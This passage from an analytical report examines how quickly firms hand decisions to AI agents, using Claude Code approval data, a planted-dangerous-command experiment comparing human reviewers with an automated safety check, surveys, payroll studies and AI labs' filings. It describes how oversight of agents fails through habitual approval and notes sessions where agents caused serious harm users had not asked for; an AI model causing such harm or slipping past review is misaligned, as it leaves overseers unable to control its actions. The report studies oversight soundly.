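| A person appears to be involved in some way | API tool calls | 73% |
| At least one safeguard appears to be present, such as restricted permissions | API tool calls | 80% |
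| The action appears irreversible | API tool calls | 0.8% |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise Claude as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work on its own and step in when something goes wrong.

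That is plausible, but the interruption figures are weaker evidence of supervision than they look. Experienced users may get more work out of each turn, which gives them more to interrupt. In the Claude Code study described earlier, a typical prompt led to about five actions for novices in a subject and 12 for experts. If new and experienced users of the product differed by that much, interruptions would fall with experience from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. People also interrupt for many reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

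Interrupting an agent also doesn't count as approval, because the agent has already started. Interruption works well for code that a programmer can restore from a saved copy, but badly for a payment that has already left the bank.

Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from experienced users finding a setting they had always wanted, since Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before each action. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out needed about five sessions a day, so they were very heavy users. The figures also count sessions rather than decisions. If auto-approved sessions contained twice as many actions as others, 40% of sessions would account for 57% of actions.

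### Reading the 73% and the 0.8%

Claude classified 73% of API tool calls as having a person involved, so the other 27% seem to have had no human oversight. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against some internal data and found that they were nearly always right when they indicated no human involvement, but sometimes indicated involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the involvement Claude could observe. The true share could still be higher, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, outside the records Anthropic can see. The figure also counts any call in which a person was "involved in some way", which is a much looser standard than sign-off.

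The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible calls. A typical example is sending an email to a customer. Weighting by reversibility requires knowing how many of those calls had a person involved. The published totals are consistent with any number from none to all, because the 27% of calls without a person far outnumber the irreversible ones. A table showing human involvement separately for reversible and irreversible calls would be more useful than either total.

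People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complexity isn't the same as stakes, but a firm that kept its reviewers for the hardest decisions would have more human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones.

Anthropic also had Claude rate risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which would be reasonable for a $10 trade but not for a $10 million one. The ratings don't include the money at stake, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

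Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programming tasks tend to involve long runs of small edits, so sampling individual calls gives them more weight than sampling tasks would. The data also come from one supplier and a few months around the start of 2026.

### The longest turns

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th-percentile turn rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which we would not expect if it depended only on models crossing a capability threshold.

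The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects that the mix of users and projects changed, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people came back from holiday with more tightly defined work. Turn length is also a crude measure, because a faster model finishes the same work in shorter turns while making just as many decisions.

Among Anthropic's own staff, a steadier group, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that existing models could work more independently than people let them. If so, the share of decisions carried out without human approval could rise quickly without any new model.

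Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Offering a choice may leave more of the decision with the user than asking them to approve a single command, though a user who always picks the first option decides little.

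### Approval by habit

A firm can have a high rate of human sign-off with almost no effective review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the product's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

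The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if the other 3% were bad. Telling a careful reviewer from a careless one requires planting a bad command and checking whether the reviewer rejects it.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research vendor, who worked in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then tested auto mode, an automated check that examines each action before Claude carries it out, on the same commands.

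| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers also became less likely to reject dangerous commands as a session went on, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The adjuster who approves four hundred payments a day would reach fifty in the first hour or so.

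Anthropic makes the product, commissioned the study and used the result to justify a change that customers wanted, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a mistake, which probably made them less careful than usual, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. A full assessment needs to include the harmless commands that the check blocks.

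In a blog post with the same title as the company's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resistance to malicious instructions.

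Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the flagged sessions may differ between the two modes for other reasons.

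The insurer's adjusters in the first table signed off claims worth 90% of the money. If they caught bad claims as rarely as the testers caught bad commands, they would effectively review only 12% of the money. They would probably do better, because they would see fifty substantial claims instead of hundreds of trivial prompts, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people look harder at larger decisions. The insurer could measure the adjusters' catch rate by planting 200 bad claims in the queue. If the rate were near 14%, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

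Anthropic argues that people should be able to monitor agents and intervene, but that regulators should not require human approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit if regulators took this advice. The experiment does support the narrower point that requiring people to click to approve each action may add little protection, but it doesn't show that people who monitor from a distance catch more problems.

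### The default changed on 14 August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how auto mode began as an optional preview for Claude users on the Team plan. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had fixed a different default kept it, and others who had chosen one might see one prompt offering to switch. Auto mode stayed optional at first for Enterprise and API customers, whose default was due to change the following month. According to an update on 22 October, most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow a week later, and Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

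In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

This change makes the unapproved share jump even if no firm has changed its mind about agents. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off. Suppose that the other three quarters used manual approval, and that four fifths of those sessions followed the new default:

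| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checks switched off | 25% of sessions | 25% |
| Auto mode | 0% | 60% |
| Manual approval | 75% | 15% |
| Sessions without manual approval | 25% | 85% |
| Dangerous commands that people would catch | 10% | 2% |
| Dangerous commands that people or the check would catch | 10% | 55% |

The last two rows apply the experiment's catch rates to every session, which is a large assumption. They show that handover and safety can increase together. People approve much less than before, and more of the dangerous commands get stopped, because one AI system now reviews another.

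The jump occurred because one supplier changed a setting. People did stop approving those actions, but this is very weak evidence about the speed of handover. A curve drawn through July and September would make it look as if AI was taking over software work within weeks. The safest treatment is to mark a series break at 14 August and measure the trend separately on each side. Users who had set their own default, and Enterprise customers before their default changed, can serve as a comparison group.

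Settings that people change themselves are better evidence of their intentions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Even this indicator may stop being useful in August, because auto mode removes most of the reason to write such rules. After that, counting the administrators who turn auto mode off would be more informative.

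One administrator can also change the default for many people at once. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Counting their sessions as 550 separate decisions to trust the agent would badly overstate the evidence.

### Where people keep the approval step

Some users already take stakes into account informally when deciding which actions need human approval. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three customers for an Anthropic article, *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had built a system that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He now uses auto mode for all of his own coding, but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code.

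An engineer at Gusto, which makes payroll and personnel software, checks each action by hand when working directly on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, an engineering manager stopped auto mode from approving Slack messages and emails to other people. These exceptions cover actions that would be hard to undo or would affect somebody else.

Vorwerck also says that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The share of work done without approval would therefore rise sharply if measured by working time, but it might rise much less if weighted by stakes, provided most users make exceptions like these. Three satisfied customers chosen by the supplier are not enough evidence that most users do. The suppliers' logs probably contain the data to check this, since they record both the type of action and whether anyone approved it.

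### VentureBeat's survey of production changes

Firms' stated plans moved in the opposite direction that summer. The technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents change production systems, the live ones that a business and its customers rely on, when automated tests are the only check. In July, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year. By August, that share had fallen to 56%, while the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

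August had 140 respondents, and 16% of them worked at companies with no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{118}} \approx 0.09$$

or nine points either way. If July's group was about as large, the margin on the difference between the two months is about 12 points. A fall of 19 points is larger than that, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

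But neither sample was random. Each month VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of readers and panel members who had chosen to take part, and the formula doesn't account for who chooses. Suppose half of all companies favoured unreviewed changes in both months. If people at those companies were three times as likely as the others to answer in July, and only 1.27 times as likely in August, the survey would show 75% and then 56%. The entire fall could come from who answered, and surveying ten times as many volunteers wouldn't fix that.

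Plumb checked one such difference, the proportion of respondents who make the final decision on AI purchases, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. These decision-makers were more favourable than other respondents, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. With August's mix, July's result would have been about 77% instead of 75%. Among decision-makers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%. The change in mix therefore doesn't explain the fall, though the July and August respondents could differ in many other ways, such as their industry or whether an agent had recently broken something.

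Of the respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that in the past 12 months at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Such failures would be a good reason to bring back human review, but the survey doesn't establish that they were why organisations did so. Respondents' spending priorities hardly changed. Human review was the area they most often expected to grow fastest, at 31% in July and 30% in August.

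The 56% also includes companies that only planned to allow unreviewed changes. Of respondents with agents, only 32% already allowed them, and the other 24% were still building towards them. A company that lets an agent correct spelling on its website counts the same as one that lets it rewrite the billing system. The figure therefore measures willingness to skip approval rather than the share of decisions carried out without it. Even so, if a better sample showed the same fall, it would count against a fast handover, because companies usually have to plan for unreviewed changes before allowing them.

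### British firms say they check

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked a broader question for its *AI Adoption Research*: how much human input or checking do businesses apply to AI's outputs or decisions? Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025 and put this question to the 700 that used AI.

| Human input or checking, 2025 | Share of businesses using AI |
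|---|---|
| Significant | 67% |
| Some | 17% |
| A little | 10% |
| None | 2% |
| It varies, or don't know | 4% |

These answers mostly concern text, since 85% of the businesses using AI used it for language and text generation and only 7% used agents. "Significant checking" may therefore mean something like reading a blog post before publishing it. In follow-up interviews, most businesses said that a person always reviewed the output. This was usually the person who had used the AI, and only a few businesses had a set procedure. Nobody planted errors to see whether the checks worked. Each company's answers came from the person responsible for its technology, who may not know what everyone else does.

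The businesses with no oversight tended to be those that used AI rarely or had only just started. One small construction company said it used AI once a month, in a very basic way, and didn't monitor it. A rise in the "none" category could therefore come from more businesses like these, without any agent taking over a decision. A rise among businesses that use agents in their operations would be more worrying, but the 2025 survey found only 59 of those, too few for a precise figure.

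The survey's second round, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewed 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026 and again covered human oversight. Each round included about 700 AI users, so the share reporting significant checking would have to change by at least five percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and somewhat more after accounting for the sample's weighting. Because businesses report on themselves, a stable share could reflect either careful review or a habit of claiming to review.

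### Decisions outside software

Decisions on claims, loans and purchase orders are closer than code edits to the operating decisions in the definition of handover. None of the sources above measures how many of them go through without sign-off. The API sample includes agents that sort customer service requests with little direction, but it doesn't show what share of any company's requests they handle. The British interviews mention construction machinery with built-in sign-off, which requires a person to authorise what it is used for.

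The trend in software may not carry over to other fields. Anthropic notes that programmers can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as producing it. It suggests that trust could grow more slowly in those fields. Difficult checks could also make human review less thorough, since an adjuster who needs an hour to check a claim properly has more reason to approve it after a glance.

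An insurer's payment system could supply most of the missing data if it recorded a few facts about each claim:

- the amount claimed, and how much the insurer could recover if the decision were wrong
- whether a person or an agent made the decision
- who approved it before it took effect, if anyone, and how long they had the file open
- whether the approval rule was the software's default or one that the insurer had set itself

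The first three would give the unapproved share, both plain and weighted, and a rough sign of habitual approval. The last would distinguish a change at the insurer from a change at its software supplier. Time spent on a file is only a hint, because a person can leave a claim open over lunch, so the insurer would still need to plant some bad claims.

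## Track headcount, hiring and output in firms that rely heavily on AI

Most firms can report how many people they employ, while they rarely publish approval records. But headcount by itself is a poor indicator of how far a firm has handed its operations to AI. A firm can hand its decisions to AI and still take on staff because it is growing. Layoffs can also mislead, because a firm that cuts staff after losing customers may tell investors that AI has made those workers unnecessary.

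### Four insurers

Suppose that four insurers start out alike, and that two years later their figures have diverged (all the numbers are invented):

| | All four at the start | Hands claims to AI | Switches to contractors | Loses customers | Hands claims to AI and grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Claims settled a year | 500,000 | 630,000 | 495,000 | 450,000 | 990,000 |
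| Claims per employee | 500 | 700 | 550 | 500 | 900 |
| Junior adjusters hired a year | 100 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Contractor spending a year | $10m | $4m | $20m | $8m | $5m |
| Claims per person, including contractors | 455 | 670 | 450 | 459 | 861 |

The last row counts every $100,000 of contractor spending as one person.

Three of these insurers have cut a tenth of their staff, but only one of the three has handed its claims over to AI. The insurer whose output per person rose most has more employees than before. Claims settled per employee correctly identifies the firms that have handed claims over, with one exception. The insurer that switched to contractors also appears to have improved by 10%. Counting its contractors as staff removes that gain, because the same number of people now settle slightly fewer claims.

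Junior hiring fell at all four firms, so it is misleading on its own. Falling junior hiring together with rising output per person is harder to explain without AI or some other labour-saving change.

Even the full set of figures shows only that an insurer needs fewer people per claim. The figures would look much the same if adjusters still made every decision but worked faster because a chatbot drafted their letters. Staffing data can therefore only supplement a measurement of the share of decisions that no person approves.

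### Hiring changes before headcount does

Suppose a tenth of an insurer's staff leave each year, and the insurer hands its operations to AI, stops hiring and lays nobody off. It would have 90% of its original staff after one year, 81% after two and 73% after three. A handover that is fast by the working definition could therefore be complete while nearly three quarters of the original employees were still on the payroll. Hiring, however, would have dropped to zero in the first month.

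The number of young employees reacts almost as quickly. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years, so a firm has to keep hiring to keep their number constant. If it stops hiring, the group shrinks by roughly a quarter a year even if nobody resigns.

Hiring is also the first thing firms cut when interest rates rise or orders fall. Because it drops early in almost any kind of trouble, a drop is only weak evidence of fast handover to AI, with a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1, unless other evidence rules out the other causes.

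### What firms say AI has done to their staffing

The US Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the answers:

| Effect of AI on total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Lowered it | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

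The answers hardly differ between small and large firms, and weighting them by employment barely changes the result. In every sector except information, at least 92% of firms reported no change.

AI use spread a good deal between the two rounds, even allowing for the broader question, but firms did not report more effects on jobs. New users may have diluted the result, because a firm that started using a chatbot last month has had little time to change its staffing.

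Among firms using AI, 10% told the Bureau that it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it performed one that nobody had been doing. Among firms where AI had taken over employees' tasks, the share reporting that it took over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. But if 18% of all firms use AI and 10% of those have given it an employee's task, that 7.1% is only about 0.13% of all firms.

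The most informative answer may be that 64% of AI users had changed nothing about the business to use it. An insurer could hardly hand over its claims department to AI without changing how claims move through the company.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about a longer period, the past three years. More than 90% reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. They expected AI to cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries, and to raise output by 0.8%. Employees in the United States instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

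An average forecast of a 0.7% fall in headcount can hide a fast handover at a few firms. If 40 firms were the same size and one lost 27% of its staff, like the insurer that stopped hiring, while the other 39 lost none, the average cut would also be about 0.7%. The distribution of the forecasts would therefore be more informative than their mean.

To answer these questions, executives also have to know what their staffing would have been without AI. An executive who left a few posts empty might honestly answer "no effect", particularly if nobody decided to shrink the department.

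### When a company blames AI for layoffs

Companies often attribute layoffs to AI too readily. An analysis by Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns against relying on companies' statements about AI. Investors and boards keep asking managers how they use it, so managers have a reason to attribute decisions to it. A chief executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

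Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI is the real cause of 10% of large layoffs, that 80% of the firms making those layoffs say so, and that 30% of the firms making other large layoffs also blame AI. An announcement blaming AI then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.7. It raises the probability that AI caused the layoff from 10% to 23%, so it is evidence, but the firm probably had another reason.

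Adding up the jobs in such announcements does not remove the bias. If blaming AI becomes fashionable, the 30% might rise to 60%, and the total would climb without any change in what AI does. Firms that fear bad publicity could also hide AI's part in a layoff, which would lower the total.

The firm's other records are a better check. If an insurer says AI replaced 200 adjusters, the share of claims it pays without human sign-off should have risen before the adjusters left. Output per remaining employee should also have risen, without an increase in spending on contractors. If the insurer advertises for adjusters again within a year, either the AI performed worse than expected or the announcement was mostly for publicity.

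### Payrolls and the 19% gap

Payroll records avoid both kinds of misreporting. ADP runs payrolls for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed group of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do, then compared monthly employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

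The paper found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. The paper's headline figure is that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

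The 19% gap is not the share of those jobs that have gone, because part of it comes from growth in the comparison group, and the two groups are not independent. Suppose each group had 100 young workers, and ten people who would have become claims adjusters took jobs in cafés instead. The groups would then have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, even though the total number of young people with jobs had not changed.

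Several details do point towards AI:

- Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, so a general slump in those occupations is an unlikely cause.
- Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, which is what one would expect early in a handover.
- Declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement their work. (This split comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, so it depends on the same classifiers as the automation share.)
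- The gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

Earlier versions of the paper had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. The current version's 19% comes from the simpler comparison, so it is not directly comparable with those figures. Comparing it with the original 13% would make the gap appear to have widened by six points in a year instead of four.

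Other details count against an AI explanation. The gap shrinks after controlling for how much education each occupation requires. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary of the revision, adds that the estimates adjusted for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up. The researchers describe their results as facts about employment, not as estimates of what AI caused.

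A more basic limitation for judging handover is that the study measures whether AI could do the work in an occupation, not whether the employer uses AI. A 23-year-old at an insurer that bans chatbots can still count as highly exposed. So the data can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring juniors are the ones that handed decisions to AI agents.

The main sample also includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, which leaves out new firms built around AI and any older ones they put out of business. The pattern holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, but they caution that ADP's clients may not represent new businesses well.

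### Studies that find little effect, or an earlier cause

Brookings reviews several studies that point the other way. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, and found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI than in others. The broad result held for several measures of exposure.

This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems. Both find no general displacement, and the household survey is too small to divide workers in their early twenties by exposure. Unemployment is also a different measure from employment. Someone who can't find a job as an adjuster and takes one in a café is not unemployed, nor is someone who returns to university and stops looking for work. The household study provides good evidence against mass layoffs caused by AI, but little evidence about a hiring freeze for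 graduates.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. Frank and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain, again starting in 2022. These findings support the pattern, but the timing casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that year.

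Interest rates could well explain the start of the decline without explaining why the gap was growing in 2026. AI plausibly accounts for some of the recent widening and little of the original drop, but none of these studies can measure its contribution, because they compare occupations, and exposed occupations differ from the others in many ways, such as how easily people can do them from home.

According to Brookings, the mix of occupations across the economy has changed about as fast over the past three years as it did after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. This is modest evidence against a fast handover across the economy, but much weaker evidence about leading firms. Job titles can also stay the same while AI takes over decisions that people in those jobs used to make.

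### Work that used to go to a colleague

Employees may change whom they ask for help before their firm changes its headcount. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looks for this shift. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults between 10 and 19 July 2026. Respondents came from a panel recruited by randomly selected address, which makes the sample more representative than one made up of volunteers.

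For each of ten common tasks, workers in the survey reported whether AI now handles "mostly all, or all" of something that they or their team previously gave to a coworker or contractor. Twenty percent said this had happened for at least one task. Data analysis came first, at 7.1% of respondents. For reading documents the figure was 5.7%, and for keeping records it was 5.3%.

The 20% includes anyone who said yes for at least one of ten tasks, so it is much higher than the figure for any single task. It also counts workers rather than pieces of work. If an insurer stops paying a contractor for a weekly report, five people on the team might all say yes because of that one change.

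Even if accurate, the figure is compatible with almost no effect on jobs. Suppose each of the 20% used to hand off two hours of work a week. That averages 0.4 hours across all workers, or 1% of a 40-hour week. A change that small would be nearly impossible to see in headcount.

Contractor spending could fall before headcount does, because ending a contract is easier than dismissing an employee. A team might stop sending work to a contractor, which would reduce the firm's contractor spending the next quarter. The department might then leave a junior post empty the next year, and total headcount would fall after that. Payroll data would miss the drop in contractor work because contractors aren't on the payroll.

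Saving time on tasks may not reduce headcount. A coworker who no longer has to prepare the data may do something more useful, and when a task takes less time, people may do it more often. In the survey, about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, possibly because people now do more of that work or do it better. Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% where it did most or all of it.

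The survey also gives a rough idea of how closely people check AI output. They used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, but only 6% with no changes. Workers who make small edits have presumably read the output, whereas many people who click through permission prompts may not have read them.

These results can't be compared with an earlier round because Epoch AI's March survey covered other topics. A second round would be more useful than a larger sample. If the share reporting delegation rose from 20% to 30% and contractor spending then fell in the same occupations, it would be reasonable to treat delegation as a leading indicator. Asking about coworkers and contractors separately would make the test more precise.

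### Anthropic hires while Claude writes the code

AI laboratories are the most advanced cases because they have the best models first and mainly do programming, which AI does well. Anthropic is also unusually easy to study because it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and companies can be sued for misleading investors in such a document.

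In an amended version, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). If headcount followed handover, the company ought to have been shrinking. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the staffing and revenue figures from the filing:

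| Anthropic | Earlier | Later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | about 940 (end of 2024) | about 5,300 (30 September 2026) | 5.6 times |
| Code per engineer per day | 2024 average | July to September 2026 | over 45 times |
| Revenue, first half of the year | $1.16 billion (2025) | $16.29 billion (2026) | 14 times |
| Revenue per employee, 12 months to 30 September | $1.4 million (2025) | $6.6 million (2026) | 4.7 times |
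| Personnel expenses, first half of the year | about $0.54 billion (2025) | $3.15 billion (2026) | 5.9 times |

The company resembles the insurer in the last column of the invented table, which handed its claims over to AI and grew. An observer would have concluded that AI was replacing nobody at the company if they tracked only headcount, or everybody if they tracked only code.

None of the output measures is very good. Total code rose about 250-fold if the proportion of engineers stayed the same, but the company's products presumably did not become 250 times better. Revenue per employee depends heavily on the sector, according to a separate Epoch AI page on the measure, with financial companies earning far more per employee than labour-intensive ones. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost three times what it spent on people. Much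 of its revenue pays for machines, so high revenue per employee partly reflects how much equipment the business needs.

Staff estimate smaller gains in their own output than the growth in code volume suggests. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, describes an internal poll of 130 Anthropic research staff about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median estimate was roughly four times the output they would have without AI, about half the multiple that the growth in code volume suggested at the time.

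One reason for the difference is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose that writing code took up 80% of an engineer's time and AI made it 45 times faster. The engineer would get through work 4.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast coding would raise that only to five times. The rest of the job, such as deciding what to build and checking the result, would then fill nearly all of the day. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. A company with that bottleneck has good reason to hire more reviewers until it trusts AI to do the reviewing too.

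### Research that Claude leads

Writing code is execution, but research also involves deciding what to try. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Under the logistic formula used for the adoption surveys, a rise from 1% to 26% in six months implies a rise from 10% to 90% in a little over seven months. That is far faster than anything in the adoption surveys, and easily fast enough for a fast handover.

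However, this estimate should be heavily discounted. Anthropic's models rated who "led" each piece of work, so a change in how they judge this could change the share. A curve fitted from a starting share of 1% is also unreliable, because that 1% might have been a few odd projects. And Claude led this work under human supervision, which may have included approving the important decisions. The estimate is still the most important one to repeat. If the share passed 50% by early 2027 with the same raters and the same definition, it would be hard to call the handover of AI research slow.

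Anthropic's stated intentions point in two directions. Europa Press quotes the company as saying that it could soon reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. The company also says it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of models safely without meaningful human oversight, and is considering a change of policy to keep people in charge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the original filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of building AI. The first position sounds like deliberate choice and the second like competition, so the company's documents can be cited for both accounts.

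### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research and development while people remain involved, with no significant end-to-end acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

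This 88% and Anthropic's 90% could both be true of one company. If an engineer tells an agent what to change and the agent writes every line, the change counts as both written by AI and steered by a person. DeepMind's measure is closer to handover because it shows that nobody directed about 12% of changes, though a person may still have approved them.

These figures are hard to compare with staff numbers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports headcount for the whole group, including advertising sales staff, so one could learn almost nothing about DeepMind from a change in that total.

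Seven weeks after Google released Argon, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a more excited account in an interview. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality and pace of recent models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks. Things may have changed since the safety report, or AI may be "a major factor" without a significant acceleration overall. Saying that AI speeds up research also makes a product interview more impressive but a safety report less reassuring. The safety report deserves more weight because it required an assessment of the question and not just a comment.

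OpenAI publishes more about tasks than about staffing. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it says it now has an automated research "intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

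Those success rates are too uneven for a firm to hand over the whole function, so OpenAI should still employ many researchers if the threshold account is right. But spending is already shifting towards agents. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users' bills for coding agents at up to $23,000 a day. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost over $5 million in a working year, enough to pay a sizeable team.

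In an AI laboratory's staffing table, spending on agents belongs beside spending on contractors. Splitting employees by function would also help. If Anthropic's sales staff had doubled while its engineering staff stayed level and shipped more, the engineering figures would show a handover in progress even though total headcount had grown.

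## Test whether rivals, new capabilities or managers' choices cause the change

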